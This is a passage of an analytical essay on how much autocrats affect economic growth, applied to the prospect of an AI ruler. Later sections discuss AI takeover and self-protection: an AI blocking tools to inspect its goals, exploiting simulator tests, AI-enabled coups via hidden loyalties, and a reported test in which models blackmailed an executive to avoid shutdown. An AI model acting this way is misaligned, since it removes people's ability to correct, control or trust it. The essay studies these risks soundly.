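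The effect also seems to fade. Easterly used Jones and Olken's data to follow countries for ten years after a leader's death. On average, about 65 per cent of any gap between a country's growth and the world average in the first five years disappeared over the next five, and later changes of leader did not explain this. At that rate, a new ruler who added 1.5 percentage points to growth at first would later add only about half a point. Under Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore grew 3 to 4 points faster than the world average for decades, so an effect of this size explains only a small part of its success.

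### Telling leadership from luck

Studies that aren't limited to sudden deaths can include many more rulers. Easterly split the variation in growth across 107 countries between 1952 and 1999 into differences between leaders' averages and fluctuations within each leader's term. In autocracies, growth within a single leader's term had a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points, while leaders' averages had one of 3.3. If autocrats steered their economies, we would expect the opposite, with growth fairly steady during each reign and shifting when a new ruler took over. Differences between leaders accounted for 29 per cent of the variance in autocracies and 55 per cent in democracies, though most people would expect the share to be higher in autocracies. Easterly made four such comparisons for autocracies with different samples, and growth varied more within terms than between leaders in three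 of them.

Even the figure of 3.3 points exaggerates how much autocrats differ, because averages over a few erratic years will differ by luck alone. To see how much, Easterly kept the real dates when leaders took and left office but replaced the growth figures with random numbers. The simulated leader averages still had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Subtracting the simulated variance from the real one leaves a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, close to Jones and Olken's estimate. In data going back to 1858, the gap between the real and simulated figures was much wider, so the size of autocrats' effect on growth remains quite uncertain.

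*Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) separates leaders' effect on growth from luck. It first measures how much of the variation in growth the real sequence of leaders appears to explain. It then repeats the measurement many times with each country's leaders in random order, keeping the length of each term. A shuffled order fits lucky streaks and long booms about as well as the real one does, so if the real order explains clearly more of the variation, leaders probably matter.

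Berry and Fowler tested whether leaders affect outcomes and found strong evidence that national leaders affect growth, more so in autocracies than in democracies. The same test detected clear effects of sports coaches on their teams, but little sign that chief executives affect how their companies perform. The test cannot identify which leaders were good, and it may miss the effects of leaders whose policies take years to work.

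These findings can be reconciled, because Berry and Fowler asked whether leaders have an effect, while Easterly asked how large it is compared with everything else that moves growth. Growth in autocracies is so erratic that an autocrat may influence the economy more than a prime minister does and still account for a smaller share of the variation in growth. In *Shrinking dictators*, Easterly and Pennings estimated that leaders account for 3 to 7 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in growth in autocracies, and 11 to 16 per cent in democracies.

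### Kings with and without parliaments

European monarchies offer another test, because succession was usually decided by birth, regardless of ability. In *History's Masters* (2020), Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer studied monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century. Using ability ratings by Frederick Adams Woods, an early twentieth-century American scholar, they found that states did better under more capable monarchs.

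Woods knew how each reign had turned out, so he may have rated kings as able because their states did well. Ottinger and Voigtländer dealt with this by predicting kings' ability from inbreeding. Royal families married their cousins for centuries, and the children of closely related parents tended to be less able. What happened in a king's reign could not affect how closely his parents were related. Since a marriage between cousins might also seal an alliance, the researchers counted kinship from earlier generations too, which the families could hardly have tracked. The differences in ability predicted from inbreeding still had a sizeable effect on how states fared and on their borders.

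A king's ability had a detectable effect on his state's performance only where he was largely unconstrained, not where a parliament checked him. Parliaments seem to have limited both the harm done by incompetent kings and the benefit from gifted ones, as the case for checks and balances would predict. The results are weaker evidence about the welfare of subjects, because a king who enlarged his territory counted as a success even though his neighbours lost land and his own people paid for the war.

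### Harm is easier to find than benefit

Jones and Olken's method could not show whether any effect of rulers comes from good ones helping, bad ones doing damage, or both. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) examines this question using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. It compares the numbers of autocrats whose countries grew unusually fast or unusually slowly with the numbers expected by chance. Autocrats with unusually fast growth were about as common as expected, but those with unusually slow growth were significantly more common.

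Next they compared growth before and after these autocrats took power. For the successful ones, growth in the first five or ten years was no different from growth before, so these rulers seem to have inherited a boom. For the unsuccessful ones, growth was significantly lower after they took power.

The result for the successful autocrats is the stronger of the two. Rizio and Skali selected rulers by the growth that occurred under them, so growth should appear to rise when the successful ones took power, even if those rulers did nothing. They found no such rise. The same selection would make growth appear to fall when the unsuccessful autocrats took power, so part of that drop may be an artefact. Selection would not explain why there were so many unsuccessful autocrats, although wars and collapsing commodity prices might explain some of them.

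It is plausible that rulers can harm an economy more easily than they can improve it. A ruler can wreck an economy alone, by printing money or seizing businesses, but needs the cooperation of millions of people to make it grow. Still, an average over many autocrats doesn't rule out a few who did real good, and there is decent evidence that some did.

Millemaci and colleagues tested whether successful autocrats cared more about the public than unsuccessful ones did, as people who hope for a benevolent ruler often assume. A ruler who cared about the public would want good schools and clinics as well as growth. If autocracies differed mainly in their rulers' benevolence, some would therefore have outstanding scores on the researchers' index of long-term government, just as some have outstanding growth. Hardly any do, so the researchers concluded that fast growth under autocracy probably comes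 from the regime's self-interest.

The index measures what governments want by what they achieve, so a kind ruler of a poor and chaotic state might score badly. This is less of a problem for the autocracies that grew fast, because they had the means to provide schools and clinics if their rulers wanted to.

### What a good record is worth

If rulers do differ, how much credit should one get when their country grows unusually fast for ten years? To estimate this, Easterly and Pennings borrowed a method that researchers use to rate schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores. A teacher with one high-scoring class may be excellent or may have had clever pupils, so the method moves each teacher's score towards the average, and moves it further when there is less evidence.

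In its simplest form, a ruler's record is the ruler's true contribution plus luck. Let a be the standard deviation of true contributions among rulers, e the standard deviation of yearly luck, and T the number of years in power. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the variance of average luck over the reign is e²/T. The variance of rulers' records is then a² + e²/T, and the part that comes from the rulers themselves is

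a²/(a² + e²/T)

This is also the share of an unusually good or bad record that we should attribute to the ruler. If a = 1 percentage point, e = 5 and T = 10, which are reasonable values for an autocracy, then e²/T is 2.5 and the share is 1/3.5, or about 0.29. With the same a and e, the share would reach 0.9 only after 225 years under the same ruler. If the country grew 4 points a year faster than average over the ten years, the best estimate is that the ruler contributed about 1.1 points and luck the other 2.9. There is still a 9 per cent chance that the ruler was worse than average, assuming contributions and luck both follow bell curves.

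The full method also adjusts for growth elsewhere in the region and under the country's other leaders. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings applied it to 646 leaders who had governed for at least three years since 1950. For 602 of these leaders, they could not tell whether the leader had helped or harmed growth.

Lee Kuan Yew is one of the exceptions. Singapore grew by 6.3 per cent a year during his thirty years in the data, and his estimated contribution to that was 2.1 points. Seretse Khama, the elected first president of Botswana, ranks first, at 3.3 points. Idi Amin and Mobutu both did measurable harm, at −2.7 and −2.0 points. But the estimate for Deng Xiaoping, perhaps the most famous benevolent autocrat, is not statistically distinguishable from zero, because Chinese growth was erratic and was also high under most of the country's other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower appears among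 the harmful leaders, partly because Europe was growing so fast while he was president.

Few historians would put Eisenhower on a list with Amin, and Easterly and Pennings do not treat their estimates as final judgments. Their method attributes everything ministers did to the leader. For example, Brazil's boom of the early 1970s counts in favour of its military president, Emílio Médici, although many people credit his finance minister. The method also underrates leaders who made lasting improvements to their countries, because the benefits continue under their successors and make the original leaders look less exceptional. Easterly and Pennings accept that their estimates probably understate what Deng and Nelson Mandela achieved.

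Raw growth figures are a poor guide to how much a leader contributed to growth. In simulations where the true contributions were known, judging leaders by average growth had a typical error of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for assuming that all leaders were equally good. Easterly and Pennings's own method had a typical error of 1.3 points, so even the best use of growth data is only slightly more accurate than ignoring it.

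Recognising a good ruler is especially hard in autocracies. The study put the standard deviation of leaders' contributions at 1.35 points in autocracies and 1.04 in democracies, a difference that could be due to chance. Yearly luck had a standard deviation of 5.0 points in autocracies and 2.6 in democracies. After five years in office, the simple formula attributes about 27 per cent of an autocrat's record to the autocrat, compared with about 44 per cent for a democratic leader. *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), the published version of the study, likewise finds that autocrats are not much more likely than democratic leaders to stand out as good or bad for growth.

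### Choosing a ruler in advance

If a long reign reveals so little, it might be better to look at candidates before they take power, when some visible traits do help. Berry and Fowler describe a study by Timothy Besley and colleagues in which growth fell when a less educated leader replaced a more educated one and rose when the reverse happened. Millemaci and colleagues cite related work in which democracies were 20 per cent more likely than autocracies to choose highly educated leaders. Brown (2017), in *Economic Leadership and Growth*, found faster growth under leaders who had studied economics, including those who had narrowly won their elections. Some of that growth came from investors who expected the new leader to cut the top rate of income tax, so it may reflect a predictable policy more than skill at governing. These traits improve the odds a little, but many educated people have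 governed terribly.

Tests before an AI took office could tell us far more about its competence than anyone has ever known about a king's. Its makers could run copies of it through 10,000 simulated reigns of ten years each. With 100,000 years of evidence instead of ten, luck almost vanishes from the formula, and the share rises from 0.29 to more than 0.999. They could also compare candidates by giving each one the same droughts, oil shocks and border disputes. With human rulers, the closest economists can get is to study what happens when one dies unexpectedly. Running human cabinets through some of the same simulated crises would show whether the AI was better than the people it would replace.

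Running more simulations removes the effect of luck but does not correct mistakes in the simulator, which would have to represent how real societies respond to policy. Even with decades of real data, economists still disagree about whether autocrats or democratic leaders have more influence on growth. An AI might also score well by exploiting the simulator's errors. If performance in the simulator had a correlation of 0.5 with performance in office, even a perfect measurement of the first would reduce the standard deviation of our uncertainty about the second by only 13 per cent.

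Under a parliament, able and foolish European monarchs produced much the same results, so their records were a poor guide to how they would have ruled without one. For the same reason, trying out an AI ruler in a town or a ministry would reveal little if officials could still overrule it. The officials would learn something from the proposals they rejected, as long as the AI proposed what it would do if nobody could stop it.

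Supporters of an AI ruler can reply that officials could remove the constraints gradually. If the AI's behavior stayed the same as officials reviewed fewer of its decisions, each step would give some reason to trust it with the next. People usually learn to trust a surgeon or a pilot this way, and it provides much better evidence than voters have when they choose a president. But a hospital or court can always intervene with a surgeon, and giving up the last veto over an AI is a different kind of step from reviewing fewer of its decisions.

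If an AI ruled the world, its record would be even harder to judge than Lee Kuan Yew's. Easterly and Pennings could compare Lee with Singapore's other leaders and with the rest of Asia. World output fluctuates less than one country's, so luck would matter less, but there would be no other governments to compare the AI with. The ruler would probably also take power just as AI was transforming the economy. If incomes doubled in ten years, nobody could tell whether the AI had governed well or whether an ordinary parliament with the same technology would have done better.

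## What a ruler gains by governing well or badly

A ruler's record is a poor guide to future conduct, so many economists and political scientists study incentives instead. They usually assume that rulers care only about themselves and ask when they would still govern well. An autocrat who gets richer as the country does may build roads without caring about the people who use them. Even a kind autocrat may have to pay a dozen generals with money meant for roads if staying in power depends on their support.

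### The bandit who stays

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson recalls a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best form of government. He reasoned that a king owns the country and will look after it, as a householder mends faulty wiring. Olson thought this was partly right and used the Chinese warlords of the 1920s to explain why. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, but he also used his army against bandits. Most people in his territory seem to have preferred him to the roving bandit White Wolf.

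A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out does better by taking only part of each harvest, because people then have a reason to plant and he will be there to tax the next crop. He may even dig irrigation canals, if the extra tax more than covers the cost. Olson called such a ruler a stationary bandit.

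To see how much the ruler will spend, suppose that spending G on public goods produces output Y(G), with each further unit of spending adding less than the one before. A ruler who takes a share t of all output ends up with tY(G) − G, and stops spending when one more unit brings in exactly one more unit of tax. At that point tY′(G) = 1, so the last unit spent adds this much output:

Y′(G) = 1/t

Spending more on canals benefits society as a whole until the last unit spent adds only one unit of output. A ruler who takes half of all output stops when the last unit adds two, because the ruler receives only half of the gain. Canals that would return between one and two units for each unit spent are therefore not built. If the ruler has only a probability p of surviving to collect the tax, the stopping point rises to 1/(pt), where t is the share of output taken. With t = 0.5 and an 80 per cent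 chance of survival, it is 2.5.

The public's loss depends on how quickly the returns to spending fall. Suppose Y = 20√G. Society does best by spending 100 to produce 200, for a net gain of 100. The secure ruler who takes half spends 25 and produces 100, for a net gain of 75, of which the subjects keep 50. The insecure ruler spends 16 and produces 80, for a net gain of 64. In this example even a greedy ruler delivers most of the possible gain, which fits Olson's view that life under stationary bandits was enormously better than anarchy.

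The ruler also chooses the tax rate, t. Higher taxes discourage work, so a selfish ruler raises them until any further increase would bring in less money. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves that a majority of voters would stop raising taxes sooner, even if they were just as selfish. When taxes shrink the economy, an autocrat loses only tax revenue, but voters lose wages too. Suppose a majority earns three-fifths of national income in the market and takes another fifth through taxes, giving it a stake of four-fifths. It stops when the last dollar it takes costs the country $1.25. In Olson's example, an autocrat who takes half of national income stops only when that cost reaches $2.

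Democracies also contain groups with only a tiny stake in the national economy. Olson calculated that a lobby whose members earn 1 per cent of national income has no reason to stop seeking gains for them until those gains cost everyone else about a hundred times as much. A patient king could therefore rule better than a crowd of lobbies, and Olson did not claim that every democracy would redistribute less than every dictatorship.

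The rule for public goods also has exceptions. In *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, McGuire (2015) found that a selfish autocrat sometimes invests more than a perfectly benevolent dictator. The autocrat's heavy taxes can shrink the economy so much that he builds extra infrastructure to win back some of the lost revenue.

### Why subjects wish the king a long life

Suppose a mill earns 100 a year, the king taxes half, and he could seize the mill and sell it for 800. A king who expects to reign for another thirty years can collect 1,500 in tax by leaving it alone (ignoring interest), but one who expects to fall next year gains more by seizing it now. Olson argued that a ruler who does not expect to stay in power behaves like a roving bandit. Such rulers confiscate property, repudiate debts and print money.

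Even a patient king has trouble reassuring investors, because no judge can hold him to a promise not to take their mills, and his successor may be desperate enough to seize them. Olson thought this problem explained why people once valued dynasties, even though a king's son is rarely the most talented candidate. A king who cares about his heir looks further ahead, and a known heir makes a war of succession less likely.

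The evidence on dynasties is mixed. In earlier work, Knutsen and Hanne Fjelde found that monarchies protect property better than other autocracies and even better than democracies. But in data going back to 1800, Knutsen found that monarchies grew about 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly than single-party regimes. A king may protect landowners' property very well without encouraging industry.

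Olson's own evidence is mostly historical. The Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain taxed as much as they could, and he knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property and contracts. Millemaci and colleagues found that fast-growing autocracies did not also govern well in other ways. This fits Olson's account too, since a selfish ruler would want growth for the revenue.

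### Whom a ruler has to please

Olson's ruler needs nobody's support, but every human ruler needs some. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) models this dependence. In its model, the selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, such as voters, party members or senior officers. The winning coalition is the smallest group of them whose support can keep the leader in power.

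The leader can spend on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private favours for supporters, such as monopolies, contracts and bribes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs ten backers, they would rather split the money and get $100 each, but if the leader needs a hundred, they would get only $10 each and prefer the public good. The leader's choice changes at fifty backers, when each one's share would equal the $20 that the public good is worth to them.

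The size of the selectorate affects how loyal a leader's backers are. A challenger can promise favours to people who desert the leader, but may drop them after winning and choose other supporters. In the model, a deserter's chance of a place in the new coalition is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a leader needs ten backers from a selectorate of twenty, a deserter has an even chance. If the selectorate has a thousand members, the chance is 1 per cent, so backers stay loyal for much less money and the leader can keep the rest. A rigged election with millions of voters helps a dictator because it makes every supporter easy to replace.

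According to this theory, the same person will govern differently depending on whose support they need. Bueno de Mesquita uses Leopold II as an example. As king of the Belgians, Leopold had to work with an elected parliament, and the country prospered. In the Congo, which he owned personally, he needed the support of only a small armed force and a few officials, and he ran a system of forced labour that killed enormous numbers of people. Mobutu, who was Congolese, later looted the same country, which is evidence against the rival explanation that Leopold ruled the Congo differently because of racism.

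### Testing the coalition theory

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tested the theory in a 2003 book and reported that larger coalitions brought longer lives, more literacy and faster growth. They had difficulty showing that coalition size mattered separately from democracy, since their measure of coalition size had a correlation of about 0.8 with democracy. They tried to control for democracy by including only the part of it that coalition size could not predict.

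Clarke and Stone's "Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival" (2008) showed that the way the book *The Logic of Political Survival* controlled for democracy credits coalition size with everything it shares with democracy, as if democracy had been left out. When they controlled for democracy properly, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed. The book had estimated that living under the largest kind of coalition adds nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy, more than four times what the corrected analysis supports.

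The theory's creators accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests. *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008) found that coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private favours, even after controlling for other features of democracy. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduced an improved measure that generally explained 30 aspects of government policy better than eight standard measures of regime type did, including in comparisons among autocracies only.

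Critics doubt that anyone can measure coalitions in autocracies reliably. Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson argue in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015) that many autocracies have no settled procedure for replacing a leader, so it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate. Knutsen used a more direct measure, based on country experts' estimates of the share of adults in groups that could endanger the regime by withdrawing their support. In 67 autocracies between 1789 and 1920, this share did not predict growth.

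This result is serious evidence against the theory's claims about growth, but weaker evidence about public goods. Few governments of the time ran large school systems or health services, so a broad coalition had fewer ways to benefit from public goods. The theory seems to explain what governments spend money on better than it explains how fast countries grow.

Large coalitions may also help the regime itself. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) reviews evidence from 1789 to 2020 that regimes with larger and more diverse support last longer. A typical regime supported by one social group had about a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in the next year, compared with less than 4 per cent for a regime supported by ten or more. Larger coalitions reduced the risk of popular uprisings but not of coups, so a dictator who mostly fears a coup may see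 little reason to please the public.

### Rulers who fear progress and talent

A ruler who would profit from development may still block it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that new technology and institutions can weaken the advantages that keep rulers in power. Suppose a railway would bring a king extra revenue worth 5, and his throne is worth 100 to him. If the railway also raises his chance of losing the throne by 10 percentage points, his expected loss is 10, so he blocks it. If he is so well entrenched that the railway raises that chance by only 2 points, his expected loss is 2, so he builds it. A politician in a competitive democracy also builds it, because voters would replace anyone who refused.

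In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers are most likely to obstruct development when they face little competition but still feel threatened. Obstruction is also more likely when rulers have more to lose, and less likely when foreign enemies threaten a backward country. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century while aristocrats in Russia and Austria-Hungary held development back. Russia's later reforms support the point about foreign enemies, since the tsar's government freed the serfs and encouraged railways after losing the Crimean War. South Korea's generals, who had North Korea across the border, built up the economy, and the middle class and industrial workers this created later helped to end military rule.

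These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* applies the model to countries whose histories were already known, and it is easy to conclude afterwards that a ruler who built railways must have felt secure.

Talented subordinates can threaten a ruler too. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) explains why. If an enemy offers a bribe to betray the dictator, an able vizier can judge the plot's chances and will join if it looks likely to succeed. A mediocre one can't tell and may stay loyal out of caution. Weak dictators therefore tend to hire mediocre people, and govern worse as a result.

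Stalin had much of the Red Army's high command shot in 1937 and 1938, and the army fought badly in Finland soon afterwards. But autocrats don't always sacrifice ability for loyalty, since a ruler who trusts enough people can choose the able ones among them. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim studied Chinese provincial leaders between 1993 and 2009 and found that fast growth improved their chances of promotion mainly if they already had ties to the top leadership.

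### An AI with no rivals

An AI ruler would not grow old or have children to enrich. If nobody could remove it, p would be close to 1, and it could plan for centuries. McGuire's model assumes a ruler who stays in power indefinitely, spends nothing on keeping power and knows exactly how people will respond to policies. A very capable AI might come close to meeting these assumptions, which no king has done.

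An AI's lack of a family is a smaller advantage than it seems. Olson pointed out that palaces and even Imelda Marcos's three thousand pairs of shoes cost little compared with what rulers spend on armies, prestige and larger territories. An AI with ambitions of its own could also spend without limit, on computing power for example. Security does not reduce t either. In the earlier example, a ruler certain to survive stops at 2 instead of 2.5, which is still far from 1.

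A secure AI would have no reason to block railways, vaccines or most other inventions. It might still block the few that could threaten it, such as a rival AI or a reliable method for people to inspect and change its goals. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, the most dangerous time would be soon after it took power, when it faced little competition but could still lose power. People might also find its motives hard to judge, because a Night Watchman AI would have good reasons to ban dangerous new AIs, and an AI that only wanted to keep its position would impose much the same ban.

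An AI ruler could avoid the vizier's problem by using copies of itself as advisers. Copies are equally able, and if they share its goals they have little reason to betray it. But they would also share its mistakes, so it would lose most of the benefit of asking for advice. If it wanted a second opinion from a more capable system with different goals, it would face the same risk of betrayal as the dictator.

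Some people who write about AI safety think that secure power would make a ruler better, because competing for power makes rulers cruel. A medieval king who lost his throne might see his family killed, so he had reason to strike first, and Russian nobles often squeezed their serfs hardest when they faced financial ruin. Somebody with complete safety and unlimited wealth could be generous and give up almost nothing. These writers also argue that most people care at least a little about others and would come to care more over decades of comfort and honest advice. They mainly have in mind a human who commands an obedient superintelligence, but a secure AI would also be free of these pressures.

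The available evidence mostly counts against the argument, although fear does explain much of what tyrants do and no ruler has ever been safe enough to test the argument fully. According to GSDRC, a service that summarises research for aid agencies, one study found that regimes with narrow support generally cut public goods and became more repressive as they consolidated their power, while those with broad support generally improved political freedoms and education. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues reported in 2015 on a laboratory game in which nobody was trying to overthrow the leaders. When leaders were given more followers and more ways to divide the money, they took more for themselves at the group's expense.

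Defenders can reply that a consolidated dictator still fears assassination, and that students playing for small sums are a poor guide to how rulers behave. But the argument has a bigger problem when applied to an AI, because it relies on the ordinary goodwill that most people have and that safety is supposed to strengthen. An AI would have to get that goodwill from its training, and if training gave it something slightly different, centuries of calm reflection might strengthen that instead.

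### When the AI's goals only partly match ours

Olson's arithmetic also applies to an AI that cares about people and about something else. Let t now be the value it places on one unit of human welfare, compared with one unit of resources for its other goals. It will spend resources on people until the last unit spent produces only 1/t units of welfare. If t is 0.05, it stops when spending another unit would produce less than 20 units of welfare.

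With the same formula as before, Y = 20√G, perfect care would produce 200 units of welfare at a cost of 100. An AI with t = 0.9 would spend 81 and produce 180. Its net gain would be 99 instead of 100, so a small mismatch does hardly any harm. An AI with t = 0.05 would spend only 0.25 and produce 10, because it would nearly always have a better use for the money, even if it hated no one.

An AI in charge of a vast machine economy would be rich enough to make people wealthy even with a small t, if its other goals have diminishing returns, so that after the millionth data centre it no longer cares much about the next one. If it values each data centre as much as the last, its wealth makes no difference, because it still stops at 1/t.

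A real mismatch might leave out some of the things people want altogether, whereas the arithmetic simply discounts all of them. An AI that cared about health and reported happiness but not about privacy would give up any amount of privacy for a slight gain in health. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that when resources are limited, pursuing a goal that omits some of what people value can eventually leave them worse off than if nobody had pursued it.

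A king needs his subjects to work and pay taxes, so he has a stake in their prosperity even if he despises them. An AI with robots to run its farms and power stations would gain nothing from educated or healthy workers. Its stake in people's prosperity would depend entirely on how much it cared about them, so Olson's reason for expecting tolerable government from selfish rulers would no longer apply.

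Governments that live on oil or foreign aid are a partial precedent for an AI ruler, because they depend little on their citizens' labour. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, found that such governments tend to respond to a threat of revolution by cutting public goods that help people organise against them, such as free assembly. Governments that depend on their citizens' work tend instead to provide more public goods and to democratise. An AI that could not be overthrown would not need to suppress anyone, but it also would not need to buy people off.

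In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied what current models value by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models answered more consistently, and some of their preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. Ariba Khan and colleagues later showed that answers to such questions depend heavily on how researchers ask them, so the exact ratio means little. Still, the developers had not intended to teach any such ratio, and a ruler with unequal concern for people could do well on average while neglecting some countries.

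An AI with goals of its own also has a reason to protect its position, because it can't pursue them after someone replaces it. Anthropic tested this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by placing sixteen models in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned from company emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of trials. The scenario left the models few other ways to protect themselves, and developers have since replaced both models, so we can't use the figure to estimate how often this happens in practice. The test does show that a system can defend its position without a family, a fear of death or any rival for power.

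### Developers as a winning coalition

An AI ruler might need human supporters at first. Someone would have to make its chips, run its data centres and supply its electricity, and anyone who could retrain it or switch it off would have a veto. Those people would be its winning coalition, which might include a few hundred employees and the main investors of one company, a cloud provider and some government officials.

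In the Harvard Growth Lab talk *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, the speaker says that winning-coalition theory covers every organisation, including corporations, where shareholders have the formal vote. The people with the formal vote may not matter most. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, and it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days.

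A coalition of a few hundred people is tiny compared with the world's eight billion. In the $1,000 example, private favours beat public goods for any coalition below fifty, because the public good was worth only $20 to each person. An AI ruler with the world's wealth to distribute could offer its backers far larger favours, such as company shares, early access to life-extending medicines, or influence over its goals. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) alleges that some utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total happiness they produce, hope to fill the universe with happy AIs and might gamble with humanity's survival to do it. Even if very few employees think this way, an AI that needed their support would have a reason to give their wishes more weight than those of ordinary voters.

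The coalition might also use the AI to take power for itself. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) points out that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that many coups failed because those people refused. AI could do their work. A head of state might order military AIs to obey one person, or a company's leaders might train hidden loyalties into systems that governments later adopt. The public might see this as rule by an impartial AI, though it would serve the few people who had shaped it.

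Davidson and colleagues recommend training AIs to refuse to help with coups and having several independent parties check them for hidden loyalties. Coalition theory suggests also requiring the consent of many people with different interests before anyone can retrain or redirect the AI. If courts, rival parties and several countries all had a veto, it would be harder to win them over with private favours than with policies that benefit everyone. Giving the same veto to a thousand engineers at one company would help less, since a favour to the company would satisfy most of them.

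This protection would last only while the AI needed human help. Once it could build its own chips and power stations and nobody could switch it off, its winning coalition would shrink to zero. It would have no cronies to pay, which would remove one of the main causes of bad government under human autocrats. But it would also have no selfish reason to keep the public healthy or free, so how it treated people would depend entirely on whether its makers had given it the right goals.

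## One-person rule compared with autocracies that have working institutions

If an AI ruler needed nobody's support, nobody inside its government could stop it. Mobutu and Saddam Hussein came close to this. Other autocrats had to deal with a ruling party, an army command or a legislature that could refuse them. Researchers have compared the two kinds of regime to see how a ruler's freedom from such checks harms a country.

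### The personalist penalty

Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, made the fullest comparison, with data on up to 179 countries between 1960 and 2010. On average, economies grew by 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.3 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.4 per cent in personalist ones. To allow for other differences between these countries, they adapted Acemoglu and colleagues' equation, replacing its term for democracy with two terms for autocracy:

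a·A(c,t) + p·P(c,t)

A is 1 for any autocracy, and P is 1 only for a personalist one. The coefficient a is therefore the difference between institutionalised autocracies and democracies, and p is the additional effect of personal rule. Because the equation controls for each country's permanent features, the estimates come from countries that switched regime type.

Scholars disagree about which regimes are personalist, so Blattman and colleagues tried six measures, along with eight ways of deciding which countries are autocracies and eight series of GDP figures. In their main data, the measures gave these values of p:

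| Measure of personal rule | Effect on income in the first year | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation: offices the ruler holds, relatives in office, freedom from party and army | −1.0% | Yes |
| Veto players: branches of government able to block a change of policy | −0.9% | Yes |
| Category: experts' sorting of whole regimes into types | −0.6% | No |
| Latent personalism: the ruler's hold over the party and security forces | +0.1% | No |
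| Executive constraints, from Polity | +0.1% | No |
| Presidentialism, from V-Dem: weak courts, legislature and other watchdogs | +0.2% | No |

If losses carry over from year to year as Acemoglu and colleagues estimated, the 1 per cent loss in the first year would grow, and a country that stayed under personal rule would end up nearly a quarter poorer than it would otherwise have been.

Two of the six results are significant, and both are strong. If six independent measures had no real connection with income, the chance of two results this strong would be about one in 700. A bigger worry is that the measures hardly agree with one another. They all classify Pinochet's Chile as personalist, for example, but they split over Mao's China. The results also depend on the GDP series used. With most of the other series, the category measure showed a larger penalty, between 0.9 and 1.1 per cent, but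 with three of them V-Dem's measure showed personalist regimes doing better than institutionalised ones.

There is therefore decent evidence of a penalty for some forms of personal rule and none for others. The two measures that show a clear penalty are also the ones that best describe an AI ruler, which would in effect hold every office and whose decisions no other branch of government could veto.

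In the main results, institutionalised autocracies never did detectably worse than democracies. With the power-consolidation measure, the estimated difference was 0.03 per cent of income in the autocracies' favour, but the margin of error was about 0.7 percentage points either way, which is as large as most estimates of the harm from autocracy in general. Institutionalised autocracies may grow as fast as democracies, but these data can't rule out a modest gap in either direction.

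### Investment, schools and unrest

Blattman and colleagues looked for the causes of the penalty by running similar regressions on other outcomes. They found signs of low private investment, poor public goods and conflict, but which of these appeared depended on the measure.

With the power-consolidation measure, private investment was about 4 per cent lower in personalist autocracies than in institutionalised ones, while public investment was about the same. The chance of a riot in a given year was 9 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 25 per cent across all countries. With the veto-player measure, private investment did not differ, but secondary school enrolment was nearly 3 per cent lower and child mortality slightly higher. The chance of civil war was almost 3 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 4 per cent. Neither measure predicted more inflation,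 less trade or fewer market reforms, so personalist rulers don't seem to manage every area worse.

The result for private investment fits Olson's point that investors have little reason to trust an autocrat's promises. Where a party or legislature has real power, the ruler's promises are more believable because its members can retaliate if he robs one of them or their friends. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2025), Gehlbach says that "whether a government can make credible commitments" probably matters most, and that democracy as such matters less.

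An AI ruler could sincerely promise to respect property, but nobody could hold it to the promise. Its defenders might answer that an AI does not have a king's moods or debts, and that people could study its past decisions in far more detail than a king's. That would reassure investors as long as they believed the AI's goals would stay the same, but they would have no power to act if they found that those goals had changed.

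### Parties, legislatures and war

In Knutsen's data from 1800 onwards, economies under personalist regimes grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than those under single-party regimes, a gap almost as large as the one for monarchies. Well-organised parties also went with faster growth. Moving from the bottom to the top of V-Dem's index of party institutionalisation, which covers features such as permanent local branches and a coherent platform, predicted 1.8 percentage points more growth a year.

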